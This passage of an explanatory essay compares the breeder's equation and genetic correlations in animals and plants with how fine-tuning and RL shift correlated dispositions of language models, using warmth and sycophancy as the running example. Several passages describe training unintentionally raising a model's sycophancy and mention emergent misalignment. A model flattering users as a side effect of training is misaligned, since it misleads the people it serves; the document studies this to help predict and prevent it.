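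Chance does not explain the results well. Le Rouzic and colleagues included genetic drift (random changes in gene frequencies, which are largest in small populations) in their predictions, but the results for the Large line still fell well outside the predicted range, and those for the Small line lay at its edge. They also considered 13 known reasons why responses in two directions can differ and found none convincing. The estimated genetic variance for length fell by about half, from 1.82 to 0.86, when they included the selected lines in the analysis. Estimates from the control line may therefore have overstated the usable variation in the selected lines.

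### When does a correlation hold against selection?

A high genetic correlation should make it hard to move two traits in opposite directions. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) tested this on the eyespots of the tropical butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*. An eyespot has a white center, a black ring and a gold ring. For ten generations, they selected two eyespots in the same direction (such as both larger or both more golden) or in opposite directions (such as one larger and the other smaller). The genetic correlation between the two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for color, so selection on size and selection on color might be expected to give similar results.

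Selecting for eyespot size in opposite directions soon produced combinations of large and small eyespots that had not existed in the starting population. In the color experiment, selection in opposite directions produced no new combinations, although selecting both eyespots for the same color worked well.

How surprising is this? The equation predicts the ratio between the two rates of response, where each rate is the response per unit of selection differential. If both eyespots have the same variances, the ratio of the opposite-direction rate to the same-direction rate is:

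[(1 − r_G)(1 + r_P)] / [(1 + r_G)(1 − r_P)]

Here r_G is the genetic correlation and r_P is the correlation between the traits as observed. The table compares the formula's results for the published correlations with the average rates of response.

| | Size | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlation | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Observed correlation | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Response rate, same direction | 0.326 | 0.137 |
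| Response rate, opposite directions | 0.313 | 0.023 |
| Ratio of the rates | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Ratio predicted by the formula | 0.84 | 0.47 |

By this rough calculation, the equation was about right for size but predicted much too large a response for color. However, the estimate of 0.68 has a standard error of 0.15, and a true correlation of 0.87, only 1.3 standard errors higher, would produce the ratio observed for color. Similar correlations can therefore lead to very different results, because small differences have large effects as a correlation approaches 1.

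In *Predicting and Analyzing the Response to Selection on Correlated Characters*, Van Dooren, Allen and Beldade compared predicted and observed responses in each of ten generations of selection on correlated traits. The predictions were more precise for some directions of selection than for others, but they were not systematically biased for or against any direction. Much of the error came from environmental effects that shifted the traits between generations, and accounting for these shifts improved the predictions considerably.

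Allen and colleagues explain the difference between size and color by how a wing develops. Cells at the center of each eyespot release a chemical signal, and the strength of that signal largely determines the eyespot's size. Each center has its own controls, so a gene can strengthen one signal without changing another. Color depends on how the surrounding tissue reacts to the signal, and this sensitivity seems to be a property of the whole wing. To check this, the researchers pierced developing wings where no eyespot normally grows, which causes an eyespot to form there. These extra eyespots were more golden in lines selected for gold than in lines selected for black. In related species, too, eyespots on the same wing differ in size but rarely in color. The researchers do not rule out other causes, such as past selection that had linked the sizes only loosely.

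In *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014) bred mice for longer shinbones without a change in body mass. The two traits had a moderate genetic correlation, 0.40 in one selected line and 0.48 in the other. The researchers ranked the mice in each family by shinbone length and by shinbone length relative to body size, and bred from those with the best combined rank. After 14 generations, shinbones in the two selected lines were 9 to 13 percent longer than in the control line, and body mass was not significantly different.

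The table gives the increase in shinbone length since the second generation, when consistent measurements began.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Predicted by the equation | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Predicted if the traits were uncorrelated | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| Predicted if selection had also favored heavier mice | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The estimates in the second and third rows imply that the correlation reduced the gain to 85 percent of what was possible in Line 1 and 76 percent in Line 2. The rule from the flock example, 1 minus the squared genetic correlation, gives 84 and 77 percent. Selection also acted against heavy mice. Without the correlation, this would have reduced the cube root of body mass by 8 to 11 percent, but selection for long shinbones counteracted the decrease.

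The equation was less accurate about the total gain, which it overestimated by more than three quarters in Line 1 and by more than a quarter in Line 2. Marchini and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to a few early generations in which both traits shrank, probably because of conditions in the mouse colony. In Line 1 the prediction was off by 7.9 percentage points, more than twice the 3.3 points by which the correlation reduced the gain. In Line 2 it was off by 2.9 points, less than the 4.2-point reduction from the correlation.

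Selection can change the difference between two traits even when their genetic correlation is 0.85. In wild radish flowers, the length of the filaments, the stalks that carry the pollen, has this correlation with the length of the tube formed by the petals. The difference between the two lengths determines how far the pollen sticks out. In *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum*, Conner, Mills and colleagues (2014) selected for a larger difference in two lines and a smaller one in two others. The difference evolved quickly over ten generations, and its response to the accumulated selection differential was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.99).

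The flock example shows how this is possible. If both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.85, the variance of the difference between them is 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3. That is 8 percent of the variance of their sum, but it is enough for a breeder to change the difference by selecting on it alone.

### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

Whether a correlation will last depends partly on its source. It can come from pleiotropy, where one gene affects both traits. It can also come from linkage disequilibrium, where different genes affect the two traits but certain variants of these genes occur together more often than expected by chance. If most sheep that carry a variant for heavy fleeces also carry a variant of another gene for heavy bodies, fleece weight and body weight are correlated even though neither gene affects both.

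Recombination breaks up such combinations. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, the members of each pair of chromosomes exchange segments, and chromosomes from different pairs are passed on independently. The association between variants of two genes shrinks each generation by the fraction of eggs and sperm in which the variants are separated. For genes on different chromosomes this fraction is one half, so after nine generations of random mating only 0.2 percent of the association remains. For neighboring genes with a fraction of 1 percent, 91 percent remains. Recombination can't weaken a pleiotropic correlation this way, because the same gene affects both traits.

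One way to test this is to let a population mate at random and see whether the correlation fades. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, mention that Conner did this with wild radish for nine generations. The correlation between filament and tube persisted, so it comes from either pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage. It probably exists because of the bees that pollinate the plant. They remove the most pollen from flowers whose pollen sticks out by an intermediate amount, which favors plants whose filaments and tubes match.

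Linkage disequilibrium can also last if selection keeps rebuilding it. Dudycha and colleagues looked for this in water fleas, which can reproduce sexually or by cloning themselves. They compared the largest and smallest clones from four lakes, two where sex is common and two where it is rarer. Frequent sex should have weakened the correlations with body size if they came from chance linkage, but made no difference if they came from pleiotropy. Instead, the correlated responses in adult size, growth and number of offspring were larger in the lakes with more sex. The researchers conclude that selection favors certain combinations of traits, that sex creates new combinations, and that cloning then multiplies the best ones. With only two lakes of each kind, some other difference between them could be responsible.

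A correlation caused by pleiotropy can still change when selection or drift makes some variants more common or universal. Genes can also modify each other's effects. Marchini and colleagues suggest that some variants in their mice might have strengthened the effect of growth genes on the shinbone but not on body mass.

### Why G changes and correlated responses become asymmetric

Steven, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, set out to change a correlation between traits without changing the traits themselves. Male white campions (*Silene latifolia*) with many flowers also tend to have thin leaves, which lose more water. An earlier experiment on this species applied the same kind of selection to flower size and removed the genetic correlation between males and females in at least one line within a few generations.

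The team chose families whose traits went against the correlation. Half had many flowers and leaves that were thick for their flower number, and half had few flowers and thin leaves. Because the two groups balanced each other, the average plant hardly changed over four generations. G changed greatly in one line and little in the other.

| | Genetic covariance (± standard error) | Genetic correlation |
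|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 116 ± 58 | 0.64 |
| Control line | 212 ± 162 | 0.52 |
| Selection line 1 | −174 ± 98 | −0.96 |
| Selection line 2 | 177 ± 174 | 0.47 |

The covariance in line 1 was as large as in the other lines but had the opposite sign. The correlation of −0.96 looks extreme partly because its denominator includes the genetic variance for flower number, which was small in this line. Steven and colleagues think one or a few genes with large effects may be responsible for the reversal. The founders of both selection lines already had weaker correlations than the base population, so the choice of founders probably contributed. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation among the founders was closest to zero in line 2, where no reversal followed.

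Selection can also change G unintentionally. In the *Brassica* experiment, the tall line's genetic variance for height fell from about 23 to 2.8 square centimeters in three generations, while the short line's stayed at about 23. The worms lost about half of their genetic variance in 50 generations. Drift should have removed less than 5 percent, so Mallard and colleagues attribute the loss to selection.

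Such changes can make correlated responses asymmetric. Selecting a trait upward may move a second trait by a different amount than selecting it downward. Selection on the first trait may also move the second, while selection on the second has little effect on the first. In 1966 Bohren, Hill and Robertson traced this asymmetry to the genes behind the covariance. Genes that raise one trait and lower the other are a common cause, especially when one variant of the gene is much rarer than the other.

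An invented example with two genes shows how this works. Each copy of variant A adds one unit to both fleece weight and body weight. Each copy of variant B adds one unit to fleece weight and subtracts one from body weight. A gene's contribution to the covariance is 2p(1 − p) times the product of its two effects, where p is the frequency of the variant. At first, A has a frequency of 0.5 and contributes +0.5, while B has a frequency of 0.1 and contributes −0.18. Suppose that several generations of selection triple the odds of each favored variant (a rise in frequency from 0.5 to 0.75, for instance, takes the odds from 1 to 3).

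| | Frequency of A | Frequency of B | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| After selection for heavier fleeces | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| After selection for lighter fleeces | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| After selection for heavier bodies | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Selection for heavier fleeces makes B more common, and B's negative contribution grows until it cancels the positive one. After that, selection for heavier fleeces no longer increases body weight. Selection for lighter fleeces nearly eliminates B, so body weight keeps falling along with fleece weight. The last row shows that selection for heavier bodies keeps increasing fleece weight, even though selection for heavier fleeces stops increasing body weight.

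All three breeders start with the same G. To predict how their results would differ, they would need the frequency and effects of each gene, but G contains only the totals. Over one generation this hardly matters, because the frequencies change little.

### Dairy cattle and the changing index

Commercial breeders select the same population for decades, which gives side effects time to build up. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, describe how breeders typically respond. While breeders selected dairy cattle mainly for production, traits such as fertility got worse. Farmers compensated with better management, such as installing sprinklers and fans against heat and inseminating cows on a fixed schedule when it became hard to tell which ones were fertile. When better management was no longer enough, breeders began to record the neglected traits and include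 them in the selection index. The United States index now includes traits such as fertility and survival as well as production.

Good management can hide a correlated response for years by maintaining a herd's performance while its breeding values fall. Breeders therefore have to estimate the genetic trend separately from the environmental one.

A trait left out of the index can keep declining. Heat tolerance has a genetic correlation of about −0.4 with production, and Misztal and Lourenco report that it deteriorated as production rose. Selection for fertility and survival offset part of the loss because these traits are also correlated with heat tolerance. For other traits that are hard to measure, Misztal and Lourenco likewise recommend selecting for a general measure of fitness, such as how long an animal stays productive.

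As growth rates rose in chickens bred for meat, the birds developed unlimited appetites, males survived less well, and fewer eggs hatched. According to Misztal and Lourenco, all breeding companies had similar problems at the same time. Drift would have given each company different problems, so this pattern suggests correlated responses, or at least a shared cause.

Genomic selection has made traits in the index improve faster and correlated traits outside it decline faster, because breeders now estimate an animal's breeding values from its DNA when it is young instead of waiting for records of its offspring. The imbalance is worse when some traits have few or unreliable records. Dairy farms have about one fertility record for each production record, but the ratio is 1 to 15 in pigs and 1 to 200 in laying hens. In an example from pigs, four generations of genomic selection improved growth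 by 0.65 standard deviations per generation and the number of piglets born dead by only 0.02.

G also changes in commercial herds and flocks. In a chicken population bred for meat, the heritability of growth fell from 0.30 to 0.14, while the heritability of milk yield in US Holsteins fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. In pigs under genomic selection, growth became less heritable and its unfavorable genetic correlation with reproduction became stronger. An index based on the old values would underestimate how much selection for growth now harms reproduction, so Misztal and Lourenco call for indices that use current estimates.

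### How far ahead can the equation predict?

Strictly, the equation predicts only one generation of change. In *A method to predict the response to directional selection*, Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad (2022) examined what happens when G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, is out of date. They used an experiment that selected for wing shape in three lines of fruit flies for 20 generations. In each generation, the researchers measured 200 flies and bred from the half whose wings were closest to the target shape. Each prediction covered one generation and used a fresh measurement of selection, but G always came from the start of the experiment.

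Predictions were poor when G was estimated from only a few hundred flies, and they improved with more flies. But in one line, even an estimate based on about 2,000 flies gave biased predictions toward the end of the experiment, because G itself had changed, which a better initial estimate could not fix.

Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad found that the equation's past errors help predict its next one. If it has overestimated the response for several generations, it will probably do so again. Their method corrects the equation's predictions using earlier differences between predicted and actual change, with a Kalman filter to separate lasting bias from random noise. Corrected predictions using a G estimated from a small sample were better than uncorrected predictions using a G from a large one. The correction requires only the trait averages of past generations, but it can't help before selection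 has begun.

The direction of change can remain predictable for longer than its size. In *Predicting the future*, a commentary on the worm experiment, Walter and McGuigan (2023) call the results strong evidence that G can keep its predictive value for at least 50 generations. G shrank in the worms, but the direction with the most genetic variance stayed the same. Such stability cannot be assumed, since one covariance in white campion changed sign in four generations. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict how G will change. When Van Dooren and colleagues estimated G again after nine generations of selection on eyespot size, the changes did not generally match those expected from the breeder's equation.

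Over much longer periods, the evidence comes from populations that have already diverged. Walter and McGuigan cite an analysis of many plant species in which genetic variation predicted roughly 40 percent of the differences between populations. They also point out that G may have come to match the direction of evolution during adaptation, rather than having determined it. Zu and colleagues warn against using a present-day G to explain past evolution. In their experiment, the G of the control line, which stood in for the ancestors, correctly predicted that selection would make plants much taller. The G of the tall plants had little variance left for height, so it would have badly underestimated that change.

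## What plays the part of the G-matrix when a neural network is trained?

Geneticists have to estimate G from the resemblance between relatives, because nobody can calculate a sheep's fleece weight from its genes. A neural network's behavior is calculated from its parameters in a known way, so the counterpart of G can be derived with calculus.

Let θ stand for the list of a model's parameters and z for the list of its disposition scores. The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each disposition and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that score rises as that parameter rises, so each row is the gradient of one disposition. (The gradient exists even if a judge gives the scores, because the average score depends smoothly on the probabilities of the answers.) A small change in the parameters changes the scores by

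Δz ≈ JΔθ

Suppose that training favors each disposition with a strength β, as selection does in the breeder's equation. The chain rule turns this pressure on dispositions into a pressure on parameters, Jᵀβ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The optimizer, the program that updates the model, multiplies this pressure by a step size η and a matrix M, the metric, which determines how far each parameter moves under a given pressure:

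Δθ = ηMJᵀβ

Putting this into the first equation gives

Δz ≈ η(JMJᵀ)β

This has the form of Δz = Gβ, with JMJᵀ, the response matrix, in place of G.

Plain gradient descent treats all parameters alike, so M drops out and the response matrix is JJᵀ. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one disposition's gradient, which measures how easily training moves that disposition. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two dispositions' gradients, which is the sum of their parameter-by-parameter products. It is positive if the parameter changes that raise one disposition also tend to raise the other, and zero if the gradients are perpendicular.

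In an invented model with two parameters, warmth has the gradient (1, 0) and sycophancy has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, so the response matrix is the same as G in the sheep flock. With η = 1, warmth and sycophancy respond to training just as fleece and body weight responded to selection.

A developer can change the response matrix by choosing another metric, whereas a breeder has to work with the herd's G. Adam, for example, scales each parameter's steps according to the size of its past gradients. Many developers train only some of the parameters, which amounts to a metric of zero for the rest. The table shows the effects of such choices in the example.

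| Metric | Correlation in the response matrix | Warmth gain left if sycophancy must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Both parameters alike | 0.60 | 64% |
| Parameter 1 moves four times as easily | 0.83 | 31% |
| Parameter 2 moves four times as easily | 0.35 | 88% |
| Only parameter 1 moves | 1.00 | 0% |

Training for warmth alone raises sycophancy by 0.6 per unit of warmth in every row, because only parameter 1 affects warmth here. Training can separate the two dispositions only through parameter 2, and in the last row it cannot separate them.

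With any of these metrics, the response matrix is symmetric, so a unit of pressure on warmth changes sycophancy as much as a unit of pressure on sycophancy changes warmth. Experiments on language models can test this prediction.

### The tangent kernel

A disposition score is an average over many test prompts, so its gradient is an average too. Under plain gradient descent, each entry of the response matrix therefore averages inner products between the gradients for individual prompts. Researchers call these inner products the neural tangent kernel. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, define it as

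K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f(x) is the model's output for the input x. If the value is high, training on one input and training on the other move the model in similar directions.

The kernel also links training examples to tests, so it can help choose data. Wang and colleagues started with 1,000 examples from a specialized field such as medicine or law and added to them the 9,000 general examples with the highest average kernel values. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 8.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 points from the specialized examples alone. Some of that gain came from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped, but the kernel did better than existing selection methods.

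Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, used the kernel to approximate how one RL step on some answers changes token probabilities in any other context, with an error proportional to the square of the step size. One part of the kernel depends only on the similarity of the model's features, which are its internal representations of the two texts just before it chooses a token. These features are often similar even for unrelated texts. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. As long as no two features point in opposing directions, this part of the update raises a rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. Tomihari suggests that this explains why models' answers become less varied after RL. It is also a reason to expect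 few zeros in a response matrix.

A few directions dominate the similarities between features. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) calculated the kernel of the output layer for 500 inputs to Llama-3-8B. The sum of its eigenvalues was only 2.4 to 5.2 times the largest eigenvalue, depending on the position in the text, whereas 500 equally important directions would give a ratio of 500. But 95 percent of the sum was spread over 176 to 199 eigenvalues, so there were also many weak directions. If dispositions have a similar structure, training will move them easily in a few combinations and slowly in most others. This is a guess, because the kernel compared texts rather than dispositions and covered only one layer.

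### The covariance law

A second form of the response matrix requires no gradients. It treats a model's possible answers to a prompt as a population, with each answer's probability as its frequency. In multi-objective RL, each answer receives several rewards, which the developer combines into one score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, proved that a small update changes the average of each reward by η times that reward's covariance with the combined score.

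They consider the update that achieves the highest average score minus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities p. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, divided by η. The best new distribution is an exponential tilt of the old one:

p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(ηs(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(ηs) over the current answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rest of the proof takes three steps, with s̄ as the current average score:

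1. For a small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, and Z is about 1 + ηs̄.
2. The new probability is therefore about p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].
3. Multiplying by the reward r(y) and adding up over all answers gives the new average reward. It exceeds the old one by η × [average of r × s − average of r × average of s], which is η × Cov(r, s).

Averaging over prompts completes the proof. If the score is a weighted sum of the rewards with weights λ, the covariance splits into one term for each reward, and the changes in all the rewards are

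Δr ≈ ηCλ

C is the covariance matrix of the rewards. It takes the place of G, and the weights take the place of β.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in four ways, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0 for warmth and another for accuracy.

| Answer | Probability | Warmth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and accurate | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm and inaccurate | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cool and accurate | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
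| Cool and inaccurate | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.5 for warmth and 0.6 for accuracy, the variances are 0.25 and 0.24, and the covariance is −0.10. The law then gives

Δwarmth ≈ η(0.25λ₁ − 0.10λ₂)

Δaccuracy ≈ η(−0.10λ₁ + 0.24λ₂)

Both rewards rise when the weights are equal, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, accuracy falls by 0.032η even though it counts toward the score. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference.

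The law holds only for small steps, because the covariances change as the probabilities change. The next table uses the exact tilt with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Total step size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.810 | 0.898 | 0.975 |
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.573 | 0.567 | 0.582 | 0.651 |

Accuracy falls at first, then recovers and ends above where it started. Once nearly all answers are warm, warmth varies little, and the small weight on accuracy starts to determine which answers become more likely. Applying the law once with a step of 5 would predict an accuracy of 0.44 and an impossible warmth of 1.4. Lu and Jiang point out that the sign can also change the other way, so that a reward improves early in training and declines later. In their experiments, negative covariances identified some declines but missed others.

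GRPO and similar algorithms also clip their updates, ignoring parts that would change a token's probability too much. Lu and Jiang proved that if a reward would rise without clipping, it does not fall with clipping, as long as the step is small and clipping removes little enough of the update.

### How the two forms fit together

The two forms agree exactly for an idealized model that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. Lu and Jiang call this the categorical case. The optimizer has to take natural-gradient steps, which means that M is the inverse of the Fisher matrix, F. This matrix measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the probabilities of the answers. Write each reward as a list with one entry per answer. For the idealized model,

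- the gradient of the average of reward r₁ is Fr₁, whose entry for an answer y is p(y) × [r₁(y) − average of r₁];
- the entry of JMJᵀ for rewards r₁ and r₂ is (Fr₁)ᵀF⁻¹(Fr₂), which simplifies to r₁ᵀFr₂;
- written out, r₁ᵀFr₂ is the covariance of r₁ and r₂ over the answers.

(Strictly, F has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same amount to all the numbers changes nothing, but a generalized inverse gives the same result.)

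Under plain gradient descent, the same model would weight each answer by its squared probability. In the example, accuracy would fall by 0.64 instead of 0.40 for each unit of warmth gained.

The covariance law is limited because a real model cannot adjust each answer separately. In the idealized model, training on one prompt leaves the answers to all other prompts unchanged, so warmth training on everyday conversations could not make answers to factual questions worse, as it did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Explaining such effects requires the tangent kernel, which links different prompts through shared parameters.

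The tilt also can't create new answers, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A behavior that never appears in a model's samples therefore has zero covariance with every reward. SFT on examples the model didn't write can still teach the behavior, as it did in the experiment with the duck character.

### Frank's law and the evolutionary derivations of optimizers

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes selection and training as one formula:

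Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ can be the average traits of a population or the parameters of a single model. The force f pushes toward better performance, the metric M scales and redirects it, the bias b adds changes from other causes, and ξ is random noise.

Frank starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average traits into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The first part comes from differences in relative fitness, w. It equals the covariance matrix of the traits, M, times the selection gradient, f, as in Lande's equation. The second part, b, is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness.

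In the flock, S was (2, 0.8) and the response was (1, 0.6), so the bias was (−1, −0.2). This is the part of the parents' advantage that the lambs did not inherit. Training has no such loss, because each update starts from exactly the parameters that the last one left. A network therefore doesn't need separate matrices for observed and inherited variation, like the P and G used for animals.

| Process | Metric | Force | Bias |
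|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | covariance matrix of the traits | regression of fitness on the traits | change between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | the same step size for every parameter | gradient | none |
| Newton's method | inverse of the curvature | gradient | none |
| Adam | a separate scale for each parameter | gradient | momentum from earlier updates |

Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The fact that gradient descent fits the law is therefore not evidence that models respond to training the way cows respond to selection.

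*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) contains the closest biological match to JMJᵀ. If traits depend roughly linearly on genes near the population average, their covariance matrix is JVJᵀ, where J describes how the traits respond to genetic changes and V is the covariance matrix of the genes. Vanchurin also suggests that evolution may follow a more efficient algorithm than simple gradient descent. Testing this would require the covariance of the random noise in evolution, which nobody has measured directly.

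Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law can classify an optimizer but can't determine what evolutionary process, if any, would produce it. Grimmer instead derives stochastic gradient descent, along with versions of Newton's method and the natural gradient, from a population that reproduces asexually with random mutations. The derivation requires a particular amount of random drift in each update. For example, if the variance within the simulated lineage stays constant, the drift has to match the variance that mutation adds. Ordinary optimizers don't add this drift, and Adam also needs a change to its momentum. A normal fine-tuning run therefore doesn't faithfully simulate evolution, although a modified one could.

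The covariance law is an identity. If we define the relative fitness of an answer as exp(ηs)/Z, a training step of any size changes the average of any reward by exactly the covariance between that reward and relative fitness. The genetic formula that needs no list of other traits has the same form. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) adds that continuous natural-gradient training of probabilities follows the replicator equation, a standard equation of evolutionary game theory in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The link between parameters and genes, however, is an analogy. JMJᵀ and JVJᵀ have the same form, but V results from the population's history, whereas M is a setting in a program.

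### One model, directed updates and no recombination

Unlike a breeder with a varied herd, a developer usually has only one model to train, but the response matrix can still be interpreted in terms of a population. If many copies of the model each had small, independent random changes of equal variance in all their parameters, the covariances between dispositions across the copies would be proportional to JJᵀ. Gradient descent moves the model as if selecting among these imaginary copies. Models from different companies are a different population, with different data and designs, so the correlations between their dispositions need not match those in JJᵀ.

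Mutations arise whether or not they help, whereas a gradient is calculated to improve the score. Even so, selection among random mutations moves a network's weights in the same direction as gradient descent on average, though more slowly. Grimmer cites a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues that randomly mutating the weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation by its effect, approximates gradient descent with added noise.

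A larger difference is that selection uses up genetic variation, while the metric of plain gradient descent stays the same throughout training. In RL, though, the population of answers does lose variance, as warmth did in the example, and once every sampled answer earns a reward equally, that reward can no longer guide the update.

Grimmer's results cover only asexual reproduction, in which offspring inherit the whole genome. Gradient descent has no recombination either. In a sexual population, recombination can gradually break down linkage disequilibrium by itself, but developers who want to separate two dispositions in a model have to write training data in which the dispositions occur separately.

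### Training examples that carry more than the intended trait

The derivation assumed that training puts pressure only on the dispositions in β. A developer who writes warm example answers intends to select only for warmth, with β = (1, 0), but the answers may also flatter the user a little, making the actual pressure (1, 0.3). With the response matrix from the example, sycophancy then rises by 0.9 instead of 0.6. Someone who knew only the intended pressure would overestimate how closely the two dispositions are linked. The researcher who had measured only body weight in the flock risked the same mistake.

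Examples also change behavior in ways that have nothing to do with the intended disposition, such as making answers shorter. One can collect all such effects in a bias term:

Δz ≈ η(JMJᵀ)β + b

Part of b is a common shift that occurs whichever disposition the developer trains. To test the equation, researchers have to fix β before they look at the side effects. If they instead chose β after training to reproduce the observed changes, suitable values would always exist as long as the response matrix has an inverse, so the equation would fit any result and predict nothing.

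### Does the kernel stay stable during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and J changes along the way. If the response matrix stays about the same, one calculation before training is enough to predict the whole run, much as a stable G would be enough to predict the response to many generations of selection.

In theory, the tangent kernel stays constant in an infinitely wide network, and researchers call training near this limit lazy. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that a frozen kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because nothing that happened inside the network during training would affect the outcome. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise contrasts a fixed kernel with the learning of new features. The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, because the model has already learned many useful features before fine-tuning starts.

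Wang and colleagues tracked the kernels of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning the models to judge the sentiment of financial texts with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The size of the kernel changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They also proved that training with such a kernel is close to training with the initial one, apart from changes in speed. At a similarity of 0.99, the error in each step is at most about 14 percent of an upper bound on the step's size.

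That may not be accurate enough for predicting side effects, since the strongest directions dominate the cosine. For example, if two response matrices both have variances of 1, but the first has a covariance of 0.7 and the second 0.9, their cosine similarity is 0.993. Under equal pressure to raise one disposition and lower the other, the model with the first matrix would still change three times as much as the model with the second (0.3 compared with 0.1). Separating two dispositions depends most on the weak directions, and a high cosine similarity is the least reliable evidence that two matrices agree in those directions.

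RL appears to change the kernel less than SFT does. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared the two on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 256 samples, and found that the kernel changed only marginally in RL and more in SFT. Internal features also shifted less in RL across the models tested. Predictions from the initial response matrix should therefore stay accurate for longer in RL.

Developers can also deliberately make fine-tuning more predictable. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, and they add a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values. With this penalty, their upper bound on how far the parameters can move levels off as training continues instead of growing. They also prove a limit on the gap between the fine-tuned model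 and its linear approximation. The proofs assume a squared-error loss, which is not the usual loss for language models. Too strong a penalty can also make the model worse at its task.

### Is training more like breeding or natural selection?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people use contraception, so training a system toward a goal does not guarantee that the system will pursue it.

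Selective breeding is closer to training than natural selection is in one important respect, because someone chooses the target. Breeders decide which traits count and under what conditions to test the animals, and they can change the index when side effects appear. Developers likewise choose the training texts, tasks and rewards. In the wild, nobody sets β, and biologists must infer it from data that can mislead them, as with the fairy-wrens.

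Dogs are a fairly hopeful example, judged by what breeders wanted. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression. Chickens are a less hopeful example, because breeders chose which traits to select for and still got unlimited appetites as a side effect.

Breeding is a poor match for the mechanism of training, however. A breeder can only choose among whole animals that chance has produced, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. A pretrained language model has also learned concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text, and later training can connect its behavior to them. Breeders had no such concepts to build on, because a wolf's genome contained no description of a good companion.

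In these respects, training is more like learning during a human life, which also makes targeted changes and builds on concepts already learned. But developers can change the rewards used in training at any time, which people cannot do with their inborn rewards. Emergent misalignment also weakens the comparison, because people rarely change their whole character after practicing one narrow bad habit.

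## How can correlations between a model's dispositions be measured?

A developer who wants to know whether warmth training makes a model sycophantic can train the model for warmth and then measure its sycophancy. This measures the correlated response directly, but it takes at least one training run per disposition. Four other methods require less compute but only predict the response, and their predictions can differ because each method measures something different.

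| Method | What it can predict | Closest counterpart in genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate warmth and sycophancy scores across many models | The sycophancy of another model from the same population, given its warmth | Phenotypic correlation |
| Sample many answers from one model and take the covariance of their rewards | The first small RL step on the same prompts | Genetic covariance |
| Take the inner product of the two dispositions' gradients | The first small update, including its effect on other prompts | Genetic covariance |
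| Steer the model toward warmth and score its sycophancy | Behavior under the same steering | Treating an animal with a hormone |
| Train the model for warmth and score its sycophancy | Another run of the same training | Realized genetic correlation |

A phenotypic correlation comes from the traits as observed, and a genetic correlation comes from the resemblance between relatives. For a realized genetic correlation, breeders select one line for trait 1 and another for trait 2. In each line, the correlated response divided by the direct response equals the genetic covariance divided by the variance of the selected trait. Multiplying the two ratios gives the squared correlation:

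r² = (change in trait 2 / change in trait 1 when selecting on 1) × (change in trait 1 / change in trait 2 when selecting on 2)

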